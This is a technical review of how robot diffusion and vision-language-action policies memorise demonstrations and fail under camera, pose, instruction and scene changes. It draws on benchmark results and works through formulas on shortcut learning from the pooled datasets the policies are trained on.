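
He and colleagues trained a standard diffusion policy to grasp a cup using images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. They recorded one demonstration with the cup at each of 30 evenly spaced positions on a table, leaving a square in the middle of the workspace empty. The data therefore contained only one way of reaching the cup at each position. After checking that the policy could reproduce the demonstrations, the researchers ran four tests.

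| Test | What they changed | What they expected if the policy generalised |
|---|---|---|
| Between known positions | The cup stood between training positions | A blend of the nearby movements |
| Across the gap | The cup moved slowly through the empty square | A blend that worked less well in the middle |
| Out of view | The cup moved gradually out of the fixed camera's view | Steadily worse movements |
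| Distractors | Extra objects such as a hammer, different lighting, or a picture of a cat or dog in place of the fixed camera's image | Worse movements as distraction grew, and erratic ones with the animals |

To measure copying, they defined a similarity score. The distance between two movements is the average distance between their matching points. Let $d$ be the distance from the policy's movement to the closest recording in the training data, and let $d_0$ be the distance from that recording to the second closest one. The score is then

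$$\mathcal{S} = 1 - \frac{d}{d_0}$$

If the two closest recordings are 10 cm apart, a movement 0.5 cm from the closer one scores 0.95, and a movement halfway between them scores 0.5. A movement 15 cm from the closest recording would score −0.5, so a policy can't get a high score by moving erratically. However, the score depends on how far apart the recordings are. A deviation of 2 cm scores 0.8 here, but only 0.5 if the two recordings are 4 cm apart.

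He and colleagues report that none of their four expectations held. In familiar scenes the score was close to 1. When the cup stood between training positions, the policy closely followed one of the neighbouring demonstrations instead of blending them. Even with the cat or dog, its movement closely resembled a recorded one. The score doesn't measure whether the movement was useful, and a robot that replays the reach for a neighbouring position may miss the cup.

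The mathematics of the ideal denoiser predicts this result for familiar images but makes no prediction for the animal pictures, so the result for those pictures is new evidence of how a trained network behaves far from its data. Most of the distracting images triggered the same recorded movement, and the policy seemed to have only one or two such fallback movements.

This fallback is dangerous because the robot repeats a reach towards where a cup once stood, whatever is there now. But an engineer could show the policy unfamiliar pictures before anyone uses the robot, note which demonstrations it replays, and keep people out of those paths. This would work only if a person's hand triggers the same fallback as a hammer or a cat, which the experiment did not test.

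### A lookup table that does the same job

If a diffusion policy mostly retrieves recordings, a program that only retrieves recordings should perform about as well. He et al. built such a program, called the Action Lookup Table. An image encoder turns each moment of each demonstration into a short list of numbers, and the table stores that list with the actions that followed. At run time, the encoder does the same with the current images, the program finds the most similar stored list, and the robot executes the actions stored with it. The researchers trained the encoder to give similar numbers to two altered versions of the same moment and different numbers to different moments.

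Both the table and the diffusion policy completed the task every time in familiar scenes. A cruder table that compared images pixel by pixel also found the right demonstration each time, but it completed the task in only 63.3% of attempts. Much of the skill therefore seems to lie in judging which images are alike. The diffusion policy has some of this skill, since it chose the correct demonstration in five of seven altered scenes. It can therefore generalise to new images, even if not to new movements.

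The lookup table can also flag unfamiliar scenes. It scores how closely the current images match the best stored entry, and if the score falls below a threshold, it flags the scene and the robot can switch to a safe behaviour. With the threshold at 0.75, the table flagged two of the seven altered scenes and retrieved the correct demonstration in the other five. With the threshold at 0.9, it flagged all seven, so it would have stopped the robot in the five scenes where the retrieved movement was right. He and colleagues found that the threshold needed careful tuning, which is harder when nobody knows what the robot will encounter. An ordinary diffusion policy's sampling procedure doesn't produce a flag, though engineers can add other warning methods.

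The table took 0.009 seconds to choose an action, while the diffusion policy took 2.65 seconds. Some of that difference probably comes from the set-up, since Chi and colleagues' diffusion policy took only about 0.1 seconds.

Equal success doesn't prove that the two programs work in the same way, because grasping a cup at 30 known positions is easy enough that quite different methods could do it. The similarity scores are better evidence because they compare the movements directly.

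A further test suggests that memorisation is hard to avoid with so little data. He and colleagues held back a third of the demonstrations and tracked the loss on them, a standard way to decide when to stop training. The loss was lowest after about 650 steps, but the policy still couldn't reproduce the movements it had trained on, so stopping then to prevent memorisation would have produced a policy that didn't work.

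### How far the cup result extends

The main experiment used one arm, one task and 30 demonstrations, and the policy took no spoken or written instructions. He et al. say they don't know whether the results hold for larger datasets. A workshop version of their paper added two simulated tasks, but the experiments are still far from the scale of a robot foundation model.

The 2026 version, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, is more informative because it compares three kinds of policy on the same data. One, ACT, predicts chunks of actions without diffusion. It blended neighbouring demonstrations but handled unfamiliar scenes badly. Another, GR00T, a vision-language-action model already trained on a lot of other data, could blend demonstrations and handle unfamiliar scenes. In their conference slides, He and colleagues present GR00T's behaviour in those scenes as a mix of blending and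 memorisation.

ACT's result means that a small dataset doesn't by itself force a policy to replay demonstrations. The training method also matters, and apparently so does pretraining. The result also shows that blending demonstrations isn't necessarily safer than replaying them. In an unfamiliar scene, a policy that produces a new movement may do worse than one that repeats a demonstrated movement.

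The word "replay" may also be too strong for some of the diffusion policy's results. A third-party summary of *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* lists the policy's similarity scores as 0.94 in familiar conditions, 0.84 with distractors and 0.69 when the cup crossed the gap. A score of 0.69 means the movement differed from the closest recording by almost a third of the distance to the next one, which is hard to call an exact copy. When the cup moved beyond the edge of the training area, the scores were 0.84 and 0.88, so if the summary is accurate, the policy's movements differed most from its recordings in the gap. An average score could also come from a mixture of exact copies and blends.

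### Whether the policy keeps several options

The usual explanation of why diffusion works is that the policy can represent several alternatives for the same scene, such as going either way around an obstacle. A policy that retrieves one recording for each image doesn't do this, so the two accounts conflict. *Much Ado About Noising* tested the usual explanation directly on flow-matching policies.

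The researchers first tested trained policies in scenes where different actions should be equally good, such as one with a T-shaped block that the robot could push round from either side. They sampled many actions from the policy for the same scene, and these formed one cluster instead of two.

The robot then executed the average of 64 samples. Its score on the T-shaped block fell only from 0.97 to 0.95, and its success rate at hanging up a tool fell from 80% to 76%. Averaging should have ruined the movement if the samples had been split between two routes.

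Finally, the researchers removed variety from the data by recording new demonstrations from a policy with its randomness switched off. On the tool task, flow matching scored 78% and plain regression 58% with human demonstrations, compared with 72% and 64% with the new ones. They conclude that variety in the demonstrations can't explain the whole advantage of flow matching. That seems right, but the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so variety may explain a good part of it on this task.

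They attribute the missing alternative actions to sparse data. Two demonstrations almost never contain nearly identical images followed by different actions, so the network can learn to base its action on small differences between images. A shadow might then determine which side of an obstacle a robot takes, and an assessor who saw it go left ten times couldn't be sure it would go left after someone moved the lamp.

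The paper also measured how policies act after a small error takes the robot off the demonstrated path. The flow policy's actions stayed closer to combinations of the expert's actions in neighbouring states than a regression policy's did, even though both policies fitted held-out demonstrations about equally well. This is a weaker claim than He and colleagues' because a combination of several demonstrations can be a new movement. The researchers couldn't explain why flow matching has this property. They also did not study large-scale pretraining, so a model trained on thousands of tasks might retain a wider range of possible actions.

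### Less copying with more data

*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how copying depends on the amount of data. In its artificial problem, the observation and the action are each a list of 16 numbers. Only the first number of the observation matters, and it determines four intervals in which the first number of the action may fall. The other 15 numbers of the action are random, so a policy can match a recorded action on all 16 only by reproducing it.

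The researchers counted an output as retrieved if it lay very close to a recorded action. With 1,000 training samples, one for each observation, the retrieval rate was high, and the policy produced only the one of the four valid options that it had seen at each observation. With 100,000 samples, almost no outputs were retrieved, and the policy used all four options much as the demonstrator did. The network and training procedure were the same in both cases, so the change came from the data.

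On unfamiliar observations, the policy trained on 1,000 samples still gave essentially a single memorised answer, which was often wrong. In 58% of these cases, fewer than 15 of its 1,000 outputs were valid, compared with 7% for familiar observations. The four intervals cover 40% of the range they span, so a single answer placed at random in that range would be wrong 60% of the time, hardly more often than the policy's answer.

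The figure of 100,000 doesn't apply to robots. In a second test, Chew Chia and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on simulated images of a robot unloading boxes from a truck. The dataset had 370,000 samples, yet in one scene all ten of the policy's proposed actions approached the same grasp, although the demonstrator could have used four. When the researchers instead recorded ten alternative actions at each of fewer moments, the policy found three of the four grasps. The 370,000 samples came from demonstrations on only 2,000 versions of the problem, and neighbouring moments in a demonstration are nearly alike, so the dataset was less varied than its size suggests. A memorising policy would settle on one grasp, but doing so doesn't prove that a policy is copying.

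Chew Chia and colleagues believe that typical robot datasets are small enough to memorise. They leave open whether the same is true of large robot foundation models.

### What pretraining on many tasks changes

The most careful evidence on larger diffusion policies comes from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). The team, from the Toyota Research Institute, trained what it calls large behaviour models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks recorded in-house. It then fine-tuned them on individual tasks and compared them with policies of the same design trained from scratch on a single task.

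Operators in the real-world trials did not know which policy was running. The team randomised the order of the policies and used an image overlay to rebuild the same starting scene for each. It ran 50 attempts for each combination of task, policy and condition on real robots, and usually 200 in simulation. These controls are much stronger than those in most developers' trials.

On 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, the fine-tuned model did significantly better than the single-task policy on three tasks in familiar conditions and on ten when the lighting, camera positions and surface textures changed. The single-task policy did better on one task in each condition. Success rates still fell on most tasks when conditions changed, so pretraining reduced the drop but did not prevent it.

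Pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a new task. When the team taught a real robot to set a breakfast table, a pretrained model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations did better than a single-task policy trained on all of them. Without fine-tuning, however, the pretrained model did about as well as single-task policies in simulation and worse than them on real robots in familiar conditions.

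These results don't show what happens in the most unfamiliar places. The team chose changes that were easy to set up and avoided those that would have made a large number of attempts fail, because frequent failures make it hard to tell which policy is better. A safety test would need to include those harder changes. The statistics also describe particular trained networks and don't measure how much results would vary if training were repeated. After the trials, the team found that a coding error had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. A smaller check in simulation suggested that correcting the error made little difference in familiar conditions but improved performance in changed ones.

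Two of the failures suggest that familiar conditions are not always safe. With the fine-tuned model, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts to turn a cup upside down in familiar simulated conditions. The freezing disappeared when the team changed the scene. In another simulated test, removing the motionless frames from the start of demonstrations helped single-task policies, but the pretrained model, which has a larger repertoire of movements it can start at the wrong time, then began unrequested tasks more often.

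The trials measured success and progress but not how closely the robots' movements matched the training data, so they can't show whether pretraining made the models compose new movements or only choose better among old ones.

### More places or more repetitions

The kind of data also matters. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) examined how a policy's performance with new objects and in new environments depends on the variety in its training. The researchers measured the gap $Y$ between the policy's score and a perfect one, and found that it roughly follows a power law,

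$$Y = \beta X^{\alpha}$$

where $X$ is the number of training environments, training objects, or pairs of the two. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the data, and $\alpha$ is negative because the gap shrinks. With the number of environments and objects fixed, they found no clear power law for the number of demonstrations. A company that wants its robot to cope with new kitchens should therefore record in more kitchens, since repeating the task in the same one will eventually add little.

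Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = -0.5$ and the gap is 0.4 after training in four environments. Sixteen environments would reduce it to 0.2 and 64 to 0.1, so each halving needs four times as many. Reaching 0.001 would take 640,000 environments. This assumes that the curve keeps falling. The researchers left out a term for error that more data can't remove, because they couldn't estimate it reliably from only six data points.

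A power law like this could help a developer predict the average score in new rooms that resemble the training rooms, but it does not describe what the robot does when it fails.

### Familiar movements in the wrong place, or new movements

When a policy is trained on little data, the movements it can make are mostly known in advance. An assessor can watch 30 recordings, and an engineer can check each path for speed and collisions. Predicting which image will trigger which movement is much harder, so the main danger is a well-executed reach at the wrong moment. The robot could also follow a path that is in none of the recordings, because the policy selects a new movement after each chunk of actions and could begin one demonstration and continue with another.

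A policy trained on enough varied data can produce actions that appear in none of its demonstrations. This lets it adapt to a new object or position, but people can no longer learn everything it might do by watching the demonstrations. The unfamiliar way π0.7 gripped a shirt when controlling heavier arms may be an example.

Diffusion policies trained from scratch on tens or hundreds of demonstrations of one task probably come close to replaying them. GR00T appears to fall somewhere between replaying and generalising, at least on the cup task. Where the π0 family and Toyota's models fall is unknown, because none of these studies compared the models' movements with their training data. The answer can't be inferred from dataset size either, since 100,000 samples were enough to end copying in one artificial problem and 370,000 apparently weren't enough in the truck simulation.

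A single model may also generalise in some cases and replay demonstrations in others. When He and colleagues trained small diffusion models on points along simple shapes, the models filled in the curve where the points were dense and copied individual points where there were large gaps. A robot foundation model might similarly compose new ways to pick up a cup, a task it has seen thousands of times, but replay one of its few recordings of an air fryer. An assessor would then need to check each skill separately.

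A developer could look for these differences by computing similarity scores for each task against all the recordings in the training set. A business that rents a model through the developer's servers can't run this test because it doesn't have the recordings.

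## Benchmarks that change the scene, the camera or the instruction

A business without access to a model's training recordings can still change the scene and count how often the robot fails. Researchers do this systematically with perturbation benchmarks, mostly in simulation. They fine-tune a model on demonstrations of a standard set of tasks and measure how often it succeeds in the original scenes. Then they change one thing, such as the camera angle, rerun the tasks without retraining the model, and record how far the success rate falls. A simulator can rebuild a scene exactly, so the researchers know what caused the drop, and they can run tens of thousands of attempts.

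Most of these benchmarks build on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks for a single arm, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Many models now succeed in about 95% of attempts at its standard tasks, but this is weak evidence of general ability. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) points to a policy with only 540,000 parameters that reaches 95.1%, although it can't read free-form instructions and is given a task number instead.

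### One change at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten openly available models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for four of the models. OpenVLA-OFT is a 7-billion-parameter vision-language-action model, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs tokens.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
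| Nothing | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Position or angle of the outside camera | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 66.4% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 24.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 63.3% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 73.0% |
| Background and table textures | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 67.7% |
| Blur, fog and other image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 75.8% |
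| Extra objects, or a moved target | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 70.3% |

Across all ten models, moving the camera lowered the success rate by an average of 62 percentage points, changing the starting pose by 60, and changing the background by 23. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but only some of them are. Some double the camera's distance from the scene or swing it round by tens of degrees, and a person steering the arm through that camera would struggle too. The changes to the starting pose are smaller, totaling between 0.1 and 0.5, presumably in radians. Even the largest would turn a joint by only about 29 degrees if it were applied entirely to that joint.

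A different starting pose leaves the objects in place but requires a different path to reach them. A policy that mostly replays recorded movements would fail in this way, though the benchmark didn't compare the models' movements with the training data. The results for moved objects also fit this explanation. For five of the models, including π0, adding unfamiliar objects to the table lowered success only slightly, but moving the target lowered it a lot. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the target's usual position more than its appearance.

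The wrist camera explains much of the resistance to poor lighting. When the researchers replaced the outside camera's image with a black frame, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts, but with both cameras black they almost never did. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its view of a nearby object stays much the same when someone knocks the outside camera. But the robot can't easily work without it, as the arm that froze in the Pennsylvania kitchen showed.

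These percentages don't estimate how often a robot would fail in a real kitchen, because the researchers chose how large to make each change. For the published version of the benchmark, they also removed scenes that all or most of the models could handle, and the published scores differ somewhat from those in the table.

### Blank, reworded and wrong instructions

Rewording the instruction lowered the ten models' scores by 25 points on average, a smaller drop than from any other change except a new background. The models may have understood the new wording, or they may not have been using the instruction much. To find out which, Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without it on tasks like the soup-can one, but much worse on long tasks with several steps.

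In the next test, the instruction named a different object in the same scene, and the goal was changed to match. Success fell almost to zero. In the published examples, a robot told to pick up the butter picked up the alphabet soup, the object named in the original instruction. The robot performed the familiar task competently, so its good score with reworded instructions did not show that it would follow a new one.

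The claim in the paper's abstract that models tend to ignore instructions "completely" seems too strong. In one of LIBERO's four task suites, all the tasks share the same objects and layout, so a model can't tell from the image which task to do. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 53.2% of the time on that suite, compared with 99.0% on the suite with the soup can. For π0 the figures were 39.3% and 70.0%. The models apparently do use the instruction when the scene doesn't determine the task, and their success then depends heavily on the exact wording.

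A newer model shows this sensitivity more clearly. Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, trained π0.5 and the smaller policy ACT on 28 simulated tasks, 16 for one arm and 12 for two, and ran 200 attempts for each task and change. ACT's success rate hardly moved whatever the instruction was, and the researchers suspect that it ignored the words altogether. π0.5 on two arms lost a large share of its original success rate under every change:

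| Instruction given to π0.5 | Average relative loss of success |
|---|---|
| Same meaning, different words | 63.6% |
| None | 72.2% |
| The instruction for another task | 87.8% |
| Random English words | 91.2% |

Paraphrasing the instruction correctly lowered performance nearly as much as giving no instruction. An operator who says "lift the pot" instead of the trained phrase may therefore get behaviour that is barely more useful than if they had said nothing.

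The result for the wrong instruction is harder to interpret. The benchmark probably kept scoring the original task, in which case a robot that attempted the other task would count as a failure, just like one that moved aimlessly. The test with the butter and the soup avoids this problem by scoring the new goal, as Ai and colleagues did when they told π0.7 to throw away the dishes.

π0.5 also performed poorly before anything changed, with average success rates of 21.2% on one arm and 12.6% on two. Part of the reason may be its training. At the batch sizes and step counts that Morgan and colleagues report, the two-arm π0.5 model processed about 1 million training examples and the two-arm ACT model about 59 million. A better-trained π0.5 might cope better with a paraphrase, so these figures describe one fine-tuned version and not the model in general.

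### Several changes at once

A robot in a new building usually faces several changes together. The simplest forecast treats each change as removing a fixed share of successes. Write $s_{00}$ for the success rate with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ for the rates under each change alone, and $s_{11}$ for the rate under both. The forecast is then

$$s_{11} = \frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

Fei and colleagues measure departures from it with a covariance. They take the successful attempts, with equal numbers of attempts in all four conditions, and ask whether the two changes occur together among them as often as chance would predict. Let $D_i$ be 1 when change $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and let $Y=1$ mean success. Their measure is

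$$\Delta_{ij} = \mathrm{Cov}(D_i, D_j \mid Y=1) = \frac{s_{00}\,s_{11} - s_{10}\,s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}$$

The expression on the right follows from their definition and shows that $\Delta_{ij}$ is zero exactly when the simple forecast holds. A negative value means the two changes together do more damage than the forecast predicts.

In this experiment, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 85.75% of attempts when only the background changed and 57.3% when only the camera moved. Given its unperturbed rate of 97.1%, the forecast for both changes together is 50.6%. The measured rate was 37.7%, about 13 percentage points lower, which corresponds to a $\Delta$ of about −0.016. The experiment covered 15 pairs of changes, with 2,000 attempts per pair. The reported gap was consistently negative, and it was statistically significant for 12 pairs. Testing each change separately and multiplying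 the results would therefore have overestimated this model's success under combined changes.

Averages can also hide which scenes fail. Sawada and Kasahara ran six models on 400 fixed combinations of task, starting state and perturbation settings. They applied six changes one at a time, then all six together with exactly the same settings. Some scenes gave what they call an emergent failure, in which the model succeeded under every single change and failed under the combination. Others gave a compensated success, in which it failed under at least one change alone but succeeded under all of them. If $R_e$ and $R_c$ are the shares of the two outcomes, the combined success rate differs from the share of scenes that passed every single test by

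$$R_c - R_e$$

so the two can cancel. With 58 of each, the two rates would match exactly, although 116 of the 400 scenes, or 29%, had changed outcome. Sawada and Kasahara found a case that large in which the difference was not statistically detectable. For a model called VLA-JEPA under mild changes, 75% of the failures in the combined condition came from scenes that had passed all six single tests.

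Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because a policy that samples its actions can succeed once and fail the next time in an identical scene. Repeated runs gave similar values of $R_e$ and $R_c$, so these totals seem reliable. But chance would also produce stable totals, so it is less certain that a particular scene would fail again.

*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models under three heavier combinations of perturbations. Each model's score is the percentage of its unperturbed performance that it keeps.

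| Combination | Mean of 12 models | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two changes to the arm's starting state and control | 16.5 | 43.0 | 52.4 |
| Four changes, to spatial layout and control | 8.5 | 17.7 | 3.5 |
| Eight changes, to images, layout and control | 2.9 | 4.9 | 0.9 |

X-VLA ranked first under the first combination and second to last under the third, so a model's ranking under one kind of disturbance is a poor guide to its ranking under another. The low scores come from something closer to a stress test than to ordinary conditions, because the researchers chose combinations that badly disrupted two reference models, one of which was π0.5. The number of individual changes also rises from two to eight, so it is impossible to tell how much of the decline comes from mixing different kinds.

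The models also often failed without any perturbation. Their average success rate was 32.9% on new tasks that resembled LIBERO's and 7.2% on tasks that differed from LIBERO's in structure, objects or wording. SimpleVLA-RL, which reportedly scored 99.1% on LIBERO, scored 8.0% overall.

### How much a small adjustment recovers

*VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that when visual changes cause these failures, the model still has the skill and the problem lies in the vision encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into numerical features. A new camera angle shifts those features, so the rest of the model receives inputs unlike those it learned from.

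They tested this by leaving almost all of π0.5 alone. Their smallest correction rescales and shifts each feature,

$$\hat{\mathbf z} = (1+\boldsymbol\gamma)\odot\mathbf z + \boldsymbol\beta$$

where $\mathbf z$ is the list of 2,048 features for a patch of the image, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\boldsymbol\gamma$ and $\boldsymbol\beta$ are the only weights that training may change. That makes 4,096 weights in a model of about three billion. With new camera views, π0.5 succeeded in 48.5% of attempts before the correction and 87.1% after it. A slightly larger adjustment inside the vision encoder, with 4.7 million weights, reached 90.8%. Fine-tuning 467 million weights spread across the whole model did no better, at 90.3%.

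This is good evidence that π0.5 could still make the right movements and that moving the camera mainly disrupted its perception of the scene. Li and colleagues also offer a proof, which is much less convincing. It assumes that similar features lead to similar actions, and bounds the remaining error by the distance between the corrected features and $\mathbf z^*$, the average features from the original camera. Setting $\boldsymbol\gamma=-1$ and $\boldsymbol\beta=\mathbf z^*$ makes that distance zero for every image, but the policy then gets the same features whatever the image shows.

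The adjustment also needs a demonstration of each task from the new viewpoint. An installer can record these after mounting a camera, but if someone later bumps it, the robot runs at the lower success rate until a person notices and records new ones. The study did not cover changes to starting poses or instructions. It did cover lighting, textures and image noise, but the correction had little room to improve performance there because π0.5 already scored between 93% and 96%.

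Training on varied scenes produces similarly uneven gains. When Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 perturbed recordings, success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The recordings contained no changes of starting pose, so it is still unclear whether training on such changes would fix the problem.

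Xiao and colleagues trained π0.5 on 11,250 recordings made under variants of their four-change combination, and its score on 11 held-out scenes rose by 31.8 points. Training on LIBERO-Plus, a larger dataset of single changes, raised the score by only 10.9 points. A developer who knows which disturbances to expect can therefore prepare a model for them. But the test used the same four kinds of change as the training, so the result is not evidence that the model would improve as much on a combination nobody anticipated.

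### Checks on real robots

Simulated scores matter for safety only if real robots fail in similar ways. Morgan and colleagues rebuilt five of their tasks on a physical arm and ran 20 attempts at each under seven conditions. Simulated success rates explained about half of the variation in the real ones ($R^2 = 0.49$). Simulation better predicted the relative effect of each change. As shares of the unperturbed rate, the simulated and real success rates differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. Some of that gap may be noise, because a success rate from 20 attempts has a standard error of up to 11 points.

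The comparison used only ACT, so we can't tell from it whether π0.5 would react to a paraphrase on a real arm as it did in simulation. The seven conditions also left out a moved camera and a changed starting pose, the two changes that reduced performance most in LIBERO-Plus.

The largest comparison on real robots takes a different approach. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, let evaluators at seven universities, including Pennsylvania, choose their own scenes and tasks. For each one, an evaluator ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which, and said which did better. To turn such votes into a ranking, the standard method gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and assumes that policy $A$ beats policy $B$ with probability

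$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

so a lead of 1 means winning 73% of the time. The team's own version also estimates how hard each task is, because two policies that both fail on an impossible task reveal nothing about which is better.

Evaluators made 612 comparisons. To check the ranking, they then ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 attempts in total. The votes predicted the ranking from all these attempts better than a conventional test of the kind developers usually publish, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. π0-FAST performed best, ahead of the version of π0 that uses flow matching.

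This was only partly an "outside" evaluation, since several of the researchers, including Pertsch, also wrote the paper that introduced π0-FAST. Blind voting at seven sites makes it hard for anyone to favour their own model, even unintentionally. A bigger limitation for safety is that everything varies at once, as in ordinary use, so Atreya and colleagues can't say whether the camera, the lighting or the wording caused a failure.

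None of these tests includes newer commercial models such as π0.7, the Gemini Robotics models or Generalist's GEN-1.5, though several cover π0.5 and VLA-GAUGE includes GR00T 1.5. Testing a model on LIBERO requires a version fine-tuned on LIBERO, which a company with private weights may have no reason to release. RoboArena could test these models without access to their weights, because a developer can keep the weights on its own server and send only the actions to the robot. π0.7 may well do better than the older models, since Ai and colleagues report that it follows instructions that contradict its usual behaviour, but that evidence comes from its developer.

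### What happens during a failed attempt

When π0's success rate drops to 6.6%, that figure doesn't distinguish between failures where the arm stayed still, missed the object, dropped it or swept everything off the table. All the simulated benchmarks above use success rates, or scores calculated from them, as their main measure, without separate rates for freezing, drops or collisions. A change that makes the robot freeze can therefore score worse than one that slightly lowers its success rate but makes it move much more violently.

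Fei and colleagues publish pictures of typical failures, most of which show the robot misjudging where an object is. In one, the arm doesn't rotate far enough to clear an extra object and hits it. In the results, this attempt counts the same as one in which the arm never moved.

RoboArena's records include videos, written explanations and a progress score from 0 to 100, and someone could search them for collisions. The progress score reflects the furthest point the robot reached, so a robot that carries a glass most of the way and then drops it can score as high as one that stops at the same point and keeps hold of it. Evaluators sometimes gave two policies the same progress score but preferred the one that moved faster or more confidently. This preference is sensible when the robot is doing the right thing, but it would also favour a robot that reaches quickly for the wrong object.

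Before a new policy enters the arena's general pool, a specially trained evaluator tries it in a few scenes, ready to intervene if it is about to damage the robot. The outcome of this screening does not count toward the ranking.

Recording contact in simulation should be fairly easy, because a physics simulator must compute which objects touch to simulate their motion. A benchmark could report the number of unintended contacts and the peak force next to each success rate, although the forces would be approximate. Colosseum V2, for example, simulates only rigid objects and omits much of the detail of friction and soft surfaces, so it could count how often an arm hits a box but could not reliably predict what the same blow would do to a hand.

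## Training experiments that trace wrong actions to the data

A robot's training recordings can sometimes explain why it reaches for the wrong object. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three consistently went to pick up a coke can instead. The policies had trained on Open X-Embodiment, which pools recordings from many laboratories. The spoon task comes from one part of the collection, Bridge, and the coke can task appears only in another, the recordings for Google's RT-1. The policies probably copied what the robot did in the RT-1 recordings because the scene looked like those recordings.

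### How a link in the data becomes a wrong action

Xing and colleagues split what a policy observes into two groups of factors. The task-relevant factors $u$, such as the instruction and the target's position, determine the right action $y$. The irrelevant factors $v$, such as the camera viewpoint and the background, do not. A policy $\pi$ has learned a shortcut if its actions depend on $v$ as well:

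$$\pi(y \mid u, v) \neq \pi(y \mid u)$$

A policy can learn a shortcut whenever the training data links a factor that matters to the task, $u$, with one that doesn't, $v$, so that $p(u,v) \neq p(u)\,p(v)$. For example, if every recording from the left-hand camera shows a cup and every recording from the right-hand camera shows a spoon, the policy can predict the action from the camera view as well as from the instruction.

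To measure the link, the researchers use entropy and mutual information. The entropy $H$ of a factor is its uncertainty in bits, which is 0 for a single fixed value and 2 for four equally likely values. The mutual information $I(u,v)$ is the number of bits that $v$ reveals about $u$. Dividing it by the average of the two entropies gives a score between 0 and 1:

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

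Suppose two laboratories contribute equal numbers of recordings and have no viewpoints, objects or positions in common. Suppose also that each laboratory varies $u$ and $v$ independently of each other. The viewpoint then reveals which laboratory made a recording and nothing more, which is worth one bit, so $I(u,v)=1$. The overall entropy of each factor is the average of its entropies in the two laboratories, plus that same bit. Substituting these gives

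$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}, \qquad C = H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$$

where the subscripts stand for the two laboratories. If each used one viewpoint and one object position, $C=0$ and the score is 1, a perfect false link. If each used four equally likely viewpoints and four equally likely positions, $C=8$ and the score falls to 0.33.

The added variety makes the link less useful but does not remove it, because the viewpoint still reveals the laboratory with certainty. A policy that looked only at the viewpoint could pick the right position every time without the added variety but only one time in four with it, so training on the more varied data would penalise that policy much more.

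The formula doesn't explain why a policy would use the viewpoint when the instruction predicts the action equally well. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks favour whichever factor differs more between sub-datasets, and they support this with an analysis of a linear model. A small invented example shows how it works. Let the right action be $y=\pm1$, the instruction $u=\pm1$ and the viewpoint $v=\pm5$, with all three signs matching in training. A linear model that starts from zero and follows the gradient of the squared error ends at

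$$\hat y = \frac{u + 5v}{26}$$

which fits the training data perfectly. If someone then gives instruction $+1$ from viewpoint $-5$, the output is $-24/26$, or $-0.92$, which is nearly the opposite action. In Open X-Embodiment, the pictures from different laboratories differ much more than the instructions do, which fits the coke can result.

Ignoring the instruction may also cost very little during training. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) shows that leaving out the instruction $\ell$ increases the uncertainty about the action $a$ by no more than the image $o$ leaves uncertain about the instruction:

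$$H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid o, \ell) \le H(\ell \mid o)$$

If the image identifies which of two possible instructions was given with 99% certainty, the instruction itself adds only 0.08 bits of information. *LangForce* (2026) gives an example from 24 simulated household tasks, where a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them.

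### How fragmented the shared data is

Xing and colleagues examined 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment that developers often use for pretraining. They compared the opening images of the recordings and found far less variety within each sub-dataset than in ordinary image collections. Even DROID, which was designed to be diverse, was less varied than those collections by several orders of magnitude. Most of the sub-datasets contain fewer than ten distinct tasks.

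The sub-datasets also share few tasks. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset, and only 3.7% of the pairs of sub-datasets have any task in common. These counts may overstate the separation, because laboratories can describe the same action in different words, and the researchers found that the instructions were fairly similar in meaning. The images, however, form separate clusters that hardly overlap, whereas ordinary image collections blend into one another. Open X-Embodiment has over a million episodes, but its structure is close to the one that gets a high score from the formula.

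### Experiments that build and break the link

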